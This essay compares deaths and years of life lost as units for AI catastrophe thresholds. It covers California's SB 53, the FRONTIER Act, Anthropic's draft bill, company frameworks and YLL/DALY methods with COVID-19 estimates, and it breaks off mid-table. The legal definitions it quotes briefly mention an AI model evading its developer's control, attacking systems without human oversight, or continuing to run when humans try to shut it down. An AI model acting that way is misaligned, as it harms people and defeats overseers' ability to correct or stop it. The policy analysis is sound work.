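# Deaths or years of life lost as the unit for counting AI catastrophe

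## What AI catastrophe definitions count today

Governments, AI companies and researchers usually define an AI catastrophe by the number of people killed or injured, or the money lost. The figure they choose serves as a threshold of harm or risk that triggers a legal duty, a safeguard or a halt. Any such threshold depends on the choice of unit. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, launches a cyberattack that disables a care home's fire safety system, and 60 residents die. A similar attack on a school kills 40 pupils. The care home attack is worse measured by deaths, but the school attack is worse measured by years of life lost.

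Suppose one attack kills 60 care home residents and another kills 40 school pupils. By death count, the care home attack is worse, because each person killed counts as one whatever their age or health. Years of life lost (YLL) add up the further years that people of each victim's age could expect to live. If the residents had about five years left each and the pupils about 70 (round figures, chosen only for illustration), the care home attack caused 300 YLL and the school attack 2,800. Healthy years lost, which health statisticians measure in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), also include time that survivors spend in ill health.

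### California's figure and where it came from

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, regulates frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. Its definition of catastrophe counts people killed or seriously injured, not years of life lost. The care home attack would be large enough to qualify, but the school attack would not unless it also seriously injured at least 11 more people.

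The wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in one of two outcomes: the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

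- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form.

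When a model's risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53, its developer mostly has to report on it. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Some incident-reporting duties have a much lower threshold. A developer has 15 days to report a theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) that leads to one person's death or bodily injury, or a loss of control that injures one person. SB 53 therefore has two thresholds for human harm, one at a single casualty and one above 50.

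In July 2025, the bill's threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September it was 50, according to the committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the hearing of 11 September. The lower threshold widened the law, but other edits narrowed it. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the September text kept only the single incident. Under the July wording, a campaign of twenty-five attacks that each killed five people could have counted as a catastrophe. Under the enacted wording it would not, unless a court treated the campaign as one incident.

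The September analysis lists many changes that legislators made to answer opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It doesn't list the lower casualty figure, which makes sense because that change was not a concession to industry.

Both analyses also make a small error in their opening summaries, which describe the threshold as a number of deaths (100 in July, 50 in September) although the definitions further down count serious injuries too. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal threshold but not the summarised one.

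New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, and lawmakers later amended it to match California's definition. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* appeared in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, groups Illinois S.B. 315 with the California and New York laws and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It groups them by their shared focus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks, which does not establish that Illinois uses the same casualty figure.

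### The same numbers in Washington

Congress has not passed a federal AI law, but 50 people and $1 billion have turned up in two competing drafts.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its definition follows California's nearly word for word but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), gives the threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", which would include an event with exactly 50 victims, but the bill requires more than 50.

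The bill would have heavier consequences than California's law. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The number used in California to determine what companies write about would therefore help determine when the government may stop them.

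Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote the second draft and shared it privately with congressional offices. Politico first reported this on 16 October 2026. Its reporter Owen Dahlkamp, quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), wrote that the government could block a model's release or use only where there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The match with California is deliberate. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft borrows language from the state's AI laws.

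The numbers are the same, but the conditions are stricter. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so the reported list omits nuclear and chemical weapons. The procedure described in the Reuters report, which CNA published as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, is also narrower. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

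Mother Jones objected that the draft's threshold was too high, because the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people or cause somewhat less than $1 billion in damage, and the law would not cover AI-powered fraud at all. This is a reasonable objection to the blocking power, but a weaker one to the draft as a whole, which would also require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. The same objection would apply to a threshold measured in years of life lost if it were set high enough.

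According to Baker Botts, no AI incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Critics could object that the threshold is higher than anything that has happened so far, and defenders could reply that a catastrophe threshold should be. Neither argument is strong, because the test concerns foreseeable risk, and past damage is only a rough guide to that.

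Other complaints had nothing to do with the casualty figure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduced, with hostile commentary, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised new language on preemption, the extent to which federal law would override state law, and said that states should keep a role in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model.

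The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, when he published an outline of possible legislation. It includes mandatory risk assessments before training, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the outline along with objections that it would not stop the most dangerous advances.

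The FRONTIER Act is also still changing. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. It won't be clear whether the rewrite keeps the figure of 50 until the full text appears.

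Some of the rival bills do not use a death count, at least as their main trigger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is based on what a system can do: accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

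Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill, which Cruz described as aimed at catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. As of 4 December, there was still no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

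### Company and research figures

AI companies set their own thresholds, and most of the numerical ones are far above 50 people. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework is closer to the state laws, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages.

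Researchers who rate AI risks use an even larger scale. In an MIT Delphi study, where experts answer a survey in rounds and see the group's replies in between, the top severity band starts above 1 million deaths or $100 billion. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering, in which analysts estimate how likely each chain of failures is and how bad its outcome would be. The paper sorts outcomes into six levels by number of deaths. These levels give a regulator more information than a single threshold does, because they separate a hundred deaths from a million. But they still count only deaths, so the care home attack can never rank below the school attack.

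Nearly all these definitions give two alternative thresholds, a number of people and a sum of money. Dividing the money by the number of people gives a rough idea of how differently the definitions set the two.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, FRONTIER Act as introduced, Anthropic's draft bill | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
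| xAI, 2025 | more than 100 killed | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | on the order of $100 million |
| MIT Delphi study, top band | more than 1 million killed | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |

Nobody who wrote these definitions claimed that the casualty and money thresholds were equivalent, and the ratios between them should not be read as the price of a life. Pairing them does produce odd results. In the MIT band, a financial disaster that costs $101 billion and kills no one gets the same top rating as a pandemic that kills 2 million people. When Californian legislators halved the casualty figure and left the money figure unchanged, they doubled the ratio of dollars to casualties without having to say anything about what a life is worth.

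### Injuries count in full, and ages not at all

The California and New York laws count the people killed or seriously injured, so a person who loses a leg adds as much to the total as a person who dies. The total must exceed 50, which means that 49 deaths and two serious injuries would qualify but 50 deaths alone would not. Neither SB 53's list of definitions nor the FRONTIER Act's includes "serious injury," which leaves open how serious an injury has to be. DALYs also include injuries but weight them by severity and duration, so a broken hip that heals in a few months would count for a small fraction of a death.

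None of the laws, bills and company frameworks described above measures harm in life-years. Their definitions don't mention the victims' age, health or remaining life expectancy.

The drafters also made the casualty figure hard to change. SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

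The FRONTIER Act requires more than a yes-or-no judgment in one place. Companies in its largest tier would face assessments of whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. To compare the care home attack with the school attack under that test, an assessor would need a unit for magnitude, and the bill's definitions do not include one.

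## How deaths are converted into years of life lost

Years of life lost come from a short calculation. An analyst sorts the dead by age, multiplies the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age, and adds up the products:

YLL = Σ D(x) × L(x)

D(x) is the number of deaths at age x, L(x) is the remaining life expectancy at age x, and Σ sums over all ages. Most disputes are about L(x), because nobody can observe how long a dead person would otherwise have lived.

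### Five deaths, worked through

The values of L(x) come from a life table. One common choice is the *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). IHME coordinates the GBD study, which estimates the health lost to each disease and injury worldwide. The table gives 84.0 further years of life at age 5, 64.1 at 25, 44.4 at 45, 25.7 at 65 and 10.0 at 85.

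If one person dies at each of those ages, the death count is 5 and the total is about 228 YLL, or roughly 46 years per death. The child accounts for 37% of the YLL and the 85-year-old for about 4%.

People who have reached 85 have already survived the risks that kill others earlier, so on average they will live past 88.9, which is the life expectancy at birth here. Subtracting each person's age from 88.9, rather than using the table, would therefore give the 85-year-old 3.9 years instead of 10.0, and a 95-year-old a negative number. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) warn analysts against this shortcut in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*.

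### An ideal table or a national one

IHME built the GBD life table from the lowest death rate recorded at each age in any place with more than 5 million people. The table shows how long people could expect to live if they had this combination of death rates, which no real population has. A national table instead shows how long people would live at one country's own death rates.

The choice of method makes a big difference. Ferenci (2022), in *The Author Replies*, calculated the years of life lost in seven ways for the same Hungarian COVID-19 deaths, about 39,500 among people over 50.

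| Method | Total YLL | Years per death |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal table (GBD 2019) | 708,695 | 17.9 |
| Hungarian life table | 423,264 | 10.7 |
| Adjusted for prior illness | 370,820 | 9.4 |
| Fixed cut-off at 85 | 425,594 | 10.8 |
| Fixed cut-off at 80 | 282,353 | 7.1 |
| Fixed cut-off at 75 | 172,642 | 4.4 |
| Fixed cut-off at 70 | 94,058 | 2.4 |

The highest total is more than seven times the lowest, with exactly the same people dead.

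The usual argument for an ideal table is fairness between countries. Life expectancy in the first year of life ranges from 54.9 years in the Central African Republic to 88 in the Nagano region of Japan (Williams, Spencer and colleagues, 2022, *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 20 countries*). With local tables, a baby's death in Nagano would count for 60% more than one in the Central African Republic, so a country's poor health would make each of its deaths look like a smaller loss.

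Williams and colleagues also found that, in their 20 countries, national tables gave totals between 9% (France) and 31% (Ukraine) lower than the world's best life expectancies did. The gap reached 48% for Ukrainian men when the researchers used the life expectancy of Ukrainian men.

The case for a national table is that it better predicts how long people would have lived. A Hungarian who died in 2021 would have gone on living with Hungarian hospitals and smoking rates, whereas the standard table assumes the world's lowest death rates. Turner and colleagues note that economic evaluations of treatments often use local tables, while global comparisons use the standard one. That division seems sensible, as long as nobody compares totals from the two kinds of table.

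The ideal life expectancy used to calculate YLL has changed over time. The older standard that most national studies used, according to *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years*, had a life expectancy at birth of 80.0 years for men and 82.5 for women. The 2010 GBD table raised it to 86.0 for both sexes, and the 2019 table to 88.9. Some researchers keep using an older table for practical reasons. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia*, for example, uses the 2010 table because it has a value for every single year of age. A law that set a threshold in YLL would therefore have to specify which edition of the table to use.

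### Fixed cut-offs

A simpler method, which doesn't need a life table, is to pick an age, often 70 or 75, and count the years between each death and that age. Deaths after that age count as zero. With a cut-off of 80, the five deaths in the example count as 75, 55, 35, 15 and 0 years lost, a total of 180.

With a fixed cut-off at age 80, anyone can check the sum, and the target is the same in every country. But a person who dies at 79 is counted as losing one year and a person who dies at 81 as losing none, although both probably had several years left. If all 60 residents in the care home attack were over 80, the attack would count as zero years of life lost. Williams and colleagues rejected cut-offs for this reason, since most people who died of COVID-19 were old.

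The result also depends heavily on the cut-off age. In Ferenci's figures, raising it from 70 to 80 triples the total. A cut-off of 85 happens to give almost the same total as the Hungarian life table, 10.8 years lost per death against 10.7, but the two methods distribute the loss differently across ages. The cut-off method counts no years lost for people who died after 85, while the life table counts some, so the cut-off method must count more years for people who died younger.

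### People who were already ill

A life table gives the average remaining years of life for everyone of a given age, including marathon runners and people with advanced cancer. Many disasters kill the ill more often than the healthy, and in those disasters the average overstates how long the victims had left.

Hungarian data made it possible to correct for this directly, because the government published the age, sex and illnesses of every person it recorded as dying of COVID-19. Ferenci (2021), in *Different approaches to quantify years of life lost from COVID-19*, searched those records for 11 long-term conditions, including cancer, diabetes, dementia and heart failure. He then entered each person's age, sex and conditions into a survival model that other researchers had built from Welsh data, and scaled the results to Hungarian life expectancy. This produced an individual estimate of remaining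 years for each person, in place of the average.

For 27,837 people over 50, the adjustment cut the loss from 10.5 years per death to 9.2, or 12%. That is less than one might expect, given that 86% of the dead had at least one of the conditions. This is probably partly because many living people of the same age have them too, so the life table already reflects much of their effect. High blood pressure, for example, is common in old age, and 68% of the dead had it. The true correction could be larger, because Ferenci had data on only 11 conditions, no information on how severe each illness was, and records full of typing errors. In an early estimate for the United States, Quast and colleagues simply reduced the loss by 25%.

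Wyper, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2022), in *Years of life lost methods must remain fully equitable and accountable*, object to any adjustment of years of life lost (YLL) for the prior health of the person who died. Their main argument is that analysts use YLL to rank causes of death, and the ranking only works if a death at 70 counts the same whether COVID-19, a stroke or a car caused it. Adjusting one cause but not the others moves it down the ranking for no good reason. They argue that a fatal road accident should not count for fewer years because the victim was frail.

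They also point out that poorer people tend to have more illnesses. The adjustment would therefore reduce the count of years lost most for the groups with the greatest health needs, and could make protecting them look less worthwhile.

Ferenci replied that comparisons over time remain possible if analysts adjust every period in the same way. For example, a daily count of years lost could show a shift of deaths towards younger people that the death count would miss. He agreed that most countries lack the individual records needed for this adjustment.

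On national health rankings, Wyper and colleagues have the better case, because uneven adjustment would distort the order. Their argument is weaker for measuring how much time one event took from the people it killed. Care home residents, for example, tend to be sicker than other people their age. The GBD table gives an 85-year-old 10 more years of life, while the illustration of the care home attack assumed about five, which halves the attack's YLL from 600 to 300.

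### Certified deaths and excess deaths

So far D(x) has meant deaths that somebody attributed to the event, for instance on a death certificate. The alternative is excess deaths, meaning all deaths in the period minus the number expected from earlier trends. Rousson and Locatelli (2024), in *Years of Life Lost to COVID‐19 and Related Mortality Indicators*, write the excess version like this, in slightly different notation:

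Excess YLL = Σ (D(x) − F(x)) × L(x)

Now D(x) is the number of deaths from all causes at age x, and F(x) is the number expected in a normal year. The two versions handle certain deaths very differently:

- A patient who dies because a hospital postponed an operation adds to excess deaths, but may never appear among the certified ones.
- Someone who catches the disease in March and dies, but would have died of heart failure in November, adds to the certified deaths. Over the whole year that person adds nothing to the excess. Statisticians call the general pattern mortality displacement when the deaths come forward by only days or weeks.

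Excess YLL can also be negative. New Zealand, which had few COVID-19 cases in 2020, gained about 37,800 years of life that year compared with 2019 death rates. Certified YLL is above zero whenever anyone dies, because even a 110-year-old has some remaining life expectancy (1.46 years for a man in the Hungarian table).

It is hard to judge whether a given number of years lost per death is high without a reference point. The statistician Marshall proposed using the average years lost per death if everyone died at the rates in the life table. For Hungarians over 50 that average is 11.1 years, slightly more than the 10.5 years lost per COVID-19 death in Ferenci's data. A below-average figure doesn't mean the epidemic was harmless. Rubo and colleagues, whose example Ferenci repeats, imagine a serial killer who murders only people over 90. The average loss per victim would be well below the reference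 point, so subtracting the reference point would make the murders count as a public health benefit.

The weak point of the excess method is F(x), the expected number of deaths. Rousson and Locatelli calculated it by applying the previous year's death rates to the current population. They advise against averaging the last three or five years when death rates are falling, because the average would overestimate expected deaths and so underestimate the excess. The baseline also becomes less reliable the further it is projected beyond the data.

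Investigators can count the victims of a school shooting or a fire, so they don't need any of this. Deaths caused by a long power cut are harder to count because they may look like ordinary heart attacks.

### Discounting

Plain YLL treats a year that the victim would have lived in 2080 as equal to a year in 2027. Economists usually discount, which means that they give less weight to benefits and costs the further off they are. At a yearly rate r, a year of life t years after the death counts for e^(−rt) of a full year. Adding up these shrinking values over the L years that the victim lost gives:

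Discounted YLL per death = (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

Discounted at 3% a year, a loss of 60 years becomes 27.8 and a loss of 10 years becomes 8.6, so the ratio between them falls from 6 to about 3.2. At a discount rate of r, no death can count for more than 1/r years, or 33.3 years at 3%, however young the victim.

| Discount rate | Loss of 60 years | Loss of 10 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
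| 1% | 45.1 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 3% | 27.8 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 19.0 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.05 |

As r grows, e^(−rL) shrinks towards zero for any L, so every death counts for nearly the same amount, 1/r, and the total multiplied by r approaches the number of deaths. The death count is therefore one limiting case of discounted YLL, and plain YLL is the other, since the formula approaches L as r approaches zero.

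With the earlier round figures, the school attack is 9.3 times as bad as the care home attack in undiscounted YLL (2,800 years against 300). At a 3% discount rate, it is still 4.2 times as bad (about 1,170 against 279). The care home attack becomes the worse of the two, as it is by death count, only when the rate passes about 22% a year. No health agency uses a rate anywhere near that. Turner and colleagues found that national guidelines mostly recommend between 1.5% and 5% for health effects.

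Whether to discount years of life at all is still disputed. One argument for doing so is that health benefits should be treated consistently with money. If analysts discount a health programme's costs but not its benefits, postponing the programme makes the costs look smaller while the benefits stay the same, so it always seems better to wait. Economists call this the Keeler-Cretin paradox, though some doubt that it matters much in practice. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on cost-effectiveness calls for two sets of results, one with health benefits discounted at 0% and one at 3%, with costs discounted at 3% in both.

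### Age weights

The first GBD study, which the World Bank published in 1993, discounted at 3% and also gave each year of life a weight that depended on the age at which a person would live it. *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* sets out the formula and the standard constants. The weight at age x was:

W(x) = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The weight given to a year of life rises from zero at birth to a peak of 1.52 at age 25, then falls to 1.23 at 45, 0.80 at 65 and 0.47 at 85. Years lived between the ages of about 9 and 55 counted for more than one year each, and years outside that range for less.

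The weights applied to years of life rather than to people. A child who died at 5 lost some low-weight years of childhood but also the higher-weight twenties and thirties, so the death still counted heavily. The table shows how each method counts the five deaths described at the start, using the remaining life expectancies from the 2019 GBD table throughout.

| Age at death | Plain YLL | Cut-off at 80 | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 3% with age weights |
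|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.0 | 75 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| 25 | 64.1 | 55 | 28.5 | 33.2 |
| 45 | 44.4 | 35 | 24.5 | 21.4 |
| 65 | 25.7 | 15 | 17.9 | 10.9 |
| 85 | 10.0 | 0 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| All five | 228 | 180 | 110 | 106 |

Discounting narrows the differences among the five deaths, and age weighting widens the gap between old and young again. A death at 25 counts for 6.4 times as much as a death at 85 in plain YLL, 3.3 times as much with discounting alone, and 9.3 times as much with both discounting and age weights. The deaths at 5 and 25 count for nearly the same amount.

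Christopher Murray, who set out the original formulas, defended the age weights by arguing that children and old people depend on the adults in between. The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson replied in 1997 that age weighting and discounting both had unacceptable consequences in a measure of disease burden. Some national teams changed the formulas. Thai researchers, in *Burden of disease in Thailand*, kept the 3% discount rate but dropped the age weights because they thought children and older people should not count for less than adults.

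The GBD researchers dropped age weights and discounting in stages. *The Burden of Disease and Mortality by Condition*, by Mathers, Lopez and Murray, presented estimates for 2001 that kept discounting but dropped the age weights. The GBD 2010 study dropped both. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* justifies this as making DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, which doesn't settle the ethical dispute. The World Health Organization made the same changes. Since then the standard measure of burden has been YLL without discounting or age weights, calculated with an ideal life table, although economic evaluations still often discount.

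Comparing older figures with new ones can therefore mislead. *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients* reports that one group of people with sleeping sickness in Zambia lost 285 healthy years with no weights, 336 with age weights, and 222 with age weights and discounting.

### Adding ill health: DALYs and QALYs

The DALY adds survivors' ill health to YLL as a second term, years lived with disability (YLD):

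DALY = YLL + YLD

YLD = number of people affected × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Panels of health experts set the early weights. Since 2010 the GBD researchers have derived the weights by asking members of the public which of two imaginary people is healthier. Critics argue that this makes the weights for conditions such as blindness too low, because a blind person can be healthy and still find life much harder.

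Suppose an attack kills ten people aged 25 and leaves 20 others with an injury that lasts 40 years and has a disability weight of 0.2 (an invented figure). The deaths add 641 YLL and the injuries add 20 × 0.2 × 40 = 160 YLD, for a total of 801 DALYs. The injuries account for a fifth of that total, whereas the injured would make up two thirds of a casualty count like California's.

Long-lasting injuries can still add substantially to the total. For the Zambian patients, counting long-term disabilities raised the total from 285 to 426 DALYs, calculated without age weights or discounting, and raised the share from ill health from 6% to 37%.

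The formula above counts all the future ill health at the time of the event. GBD now calculates YLD differently, by multiplying the number of people living with a condition in a given year by the condition's weight. That works well for tracking a population's health from year to year, but it would be a poor fit for a threshold on a single incident, because the harm from one attack would be counted gradually over decades.

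A QALY is a year in full health. QALYs measure the health people have and DALYs measure the health they have lost, so a treatment gains QALYs and averts DALYs. The two also use different weights. QALY weights come from people's preferences between states of health, usually those of the local population, and can fall below zero for states people rate as worse than being dead.

DALYs and QALYs also treat ordinary old age differently. The YLL part of a DALY counts every lost year as a full healthy year. To count the QALYs lost to a death, an analyst should multiply each lost year by the average quality of life at that age, which declines as people get older. In an English study that Turner and colleagues cite, men's life expectancy at birth was 79.7 years, but only 68.2 when adjusted for quality. A death at 85 therefore counts as fewer QALYs lost than DALYs when both calculations use the same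 life table. If the analyst uses the victim's own health instead of the average, the death of someone who was already disabled counts as even fewer QALYs lost, and the objection that Wyper and colleagues raised against adjusting for illness applies again.

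## What the COVID-19 estimates found

COVID-19 killed mostly older people, many of whom were already ill, so it should look milder in years of life lost than in deaths. From early 2020, commentators and epidemiologists argued about how much milder. Estimates that cover many countries range from about 9 to 16 years of life lost per death, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

### From 16 years per death to 9

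For *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* (2021), Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues collected the ages of 1,279,866 people whose deaths national authorities had attributed to COVID-19 by 6 January 2021. Using each country's own life expectancies, they calculated that these people lost 20.5 million years of life, an average of 16 per death.

The average number of years lost per death may seem high for people who died at an average age of 72.9, because it combines people over 75 with younger people who lost far more years each. People over 75 made up most of the dead but accounted for 25% of the years lost. People aged 55 to 75 accounted for 44.9%, and people under 55 for 30.2%. Those shares imply that the over-75s lost at most about 8 years each on average, and everyone else at least 24. The under-55s accounted for more of the loss than the over-75s in poorer countries, and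 for less in richer ones.

*Premature mortality attributable to COVID-19* (Pagola Ugarte, Achilleos and colleagues, 2022) found a much lower figure of 8.7 years of life lost per death. It covered 442,677 deaths in 17 countries up to the end of August 2020. It counted years lost only up to age 80, so deaths after that age raised the death total without adding any years. In 11 of the 17 countries, the age group with the most deaths began at 80 or later.

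National averages in this study ranged from 2.7 years per death in Australia to 19.3 in Ukraine. The Ukrainian figure may be too high. Pagola Ugarte and colleagues had to split Ukraine's broad age groups, and warn that estimates are less reliable for countries that report deaths this way. The 20-country study by Williams and colleagues, which covers a longer period, gives 14.7 years per death using Ukrainian life expectancies.

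The totals in the 17-country study also don't match its headline average. Dividing its 4,210,654 years by its 442,677 deaths gives 9.5, not 8.7, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Most likely they averaged the 17 national figures without weighting them, so that a country with 18 deaths counted as much as one with 185,083. The figures by sex support this explanation. The paper gives 9.5 years per death for men and 7.4 for women, and an average over all deaths would have to fall between those two, but the totals give 9.5. If so, 9.5 is the study's average per death, and 8.7 is the average of the national figures.

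Estimates of the years of life lost per US death varied with the method, even when they covered almost the same deaths. With the cut-off at 80, Pagola Ugarte and colleagues found 7.9 years per death up to the end of August 2020. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, a cost-benefit analysis of the first wave, used the US life table and found 13.8 years per death up to 1 August. A difference like that would matter if a law set a threshold in years of life lost. It would take 50 deaths to reach a threshold of 800 years at 16 years each, but 92 deaths at 8.7 years each.

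The choice of life table has a smaller effect than the cut-off. For Austria's 10,534 deaths, data from Williams and colleagues give an average of 10.2 years of life lost per death using Austrian life expectancies and 12.6 using the highest in the world. Across all 20 countries, with about 1.36 million deaths up to August 2021, the averages are 12.5 and 15.3 years. Even the averages based on national life expectancies are slightly too high, because the researchers applied the life expectancy of the longer-lived sex, nearly always women, to everyone.

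### Years lost above the normal level

All of these figures use certified deaths. To check for missed deaths, Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues also calculated years lost from excess deaths in 19 countries. On average, this gave about three times as many years as recorded COVID-19 deaths. The two totals matched in Belgium, but the excess-death total was more than 12 times as high in Croatia, Greece and South Korea.

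The South Korean result is a reason for caution about the factor of three. Rousson and Locatelli compared 2020 with the death rates of 2019 and found that South Koreans lost about 92,700 fewer years of life than expected. *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020* (Islam, Jdanov and colleagues, 2021) found no clear change there. When a country has few recorded COVID-19 deaths, a small shift in the baseline can produce a very large ratio.

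Islam and colleagues studied 37 upper-middle- and high-income countries and found that 31 lost more years of life in 2020 than expected. They based the expected level on the trend in death rates between 2005 and 2019, and calculated the years lost to each death with the World Health Organization's standard life table. Those 31 countries lost more than 222 million years of life from all causes, 28.1 million more than expected (95% confidence interval 26.8 million to 29.5 million), an excess of about 14%.

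One estimate for the United States in 2020, 3,380 excess years of life lost per 100,000 people, works out at about 11 million years in total. Rousson and Locatelli put the loss at 7.6 million. The two differ because of their assumptions, and neither is a mistake. The higher estimate uses an ideal life table and assumes that death rates would have kept falling, while the lower one uses American life expectancy and assumes that death rates would have stayed at their 2019 level.

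Totals in the millions are hard to picture, so Rousson and Locatelli also divided them by the number of people who would have been alive without the pandemic. The American loss was 8.5 days per person. Bulgaria had the largest loss of their 30 countries, at 9.9 days, and Japan gained 1.1 days. These losses are much smaller than the fall in life expectancy, which was 2.2 years for American men, because life expectancy describes an imaginary newborn who spends a whole life under the death rates of 2020, while the real population lived under them for only one year.

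*Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 49 countries* (Espinosa, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reported 85.6 million years lost and 2,724,463 deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is 31 years per death, about twice the highest average above. The formula subtracts each person's age from life expectancy and, as printed, counts nothing for people who had already passed it. This should give a low figure, much as a cut-off at 80 does. An average of 31 would require the typical victim to have died at around 50, yet the paper reports that older adults had the most deaths. The total is probably wrong, and using it would be unwise.

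### Would the victims soon have died anyway?

Early in the pandemic, some commentators argued that COVID-19 was killing people who had only a year or two left to live. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues note that several governments used a similar argument to justify their policies. If this were true, estimates of 16 or even 9 years of life lost per death would be far too high.

Part of the claim came from mistakenly comparing the ages of the dead with life expectancy at birth. But it also includes the reasonable objection that the victims were sicker than other people their age.

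Hanlon, Chadwick and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19*, tested the objection with the little data available in March 2020. Italian officials had published the ages of 6,801 people who died and the illnesses of about 700 of them. The researchers used these statistics to simulate 10,000 patients with realistic combinations of 11 long-term conditions. They then estimated how long each simulated patient would have lived, using the health records of about 850,000 people over 49 in Wales. Ferenci later applied the same survival model to the individual Hungarian records.

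| Deaths studied (people over 50) | Years per death by age and sex alone | Adjusted for 11 conditions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
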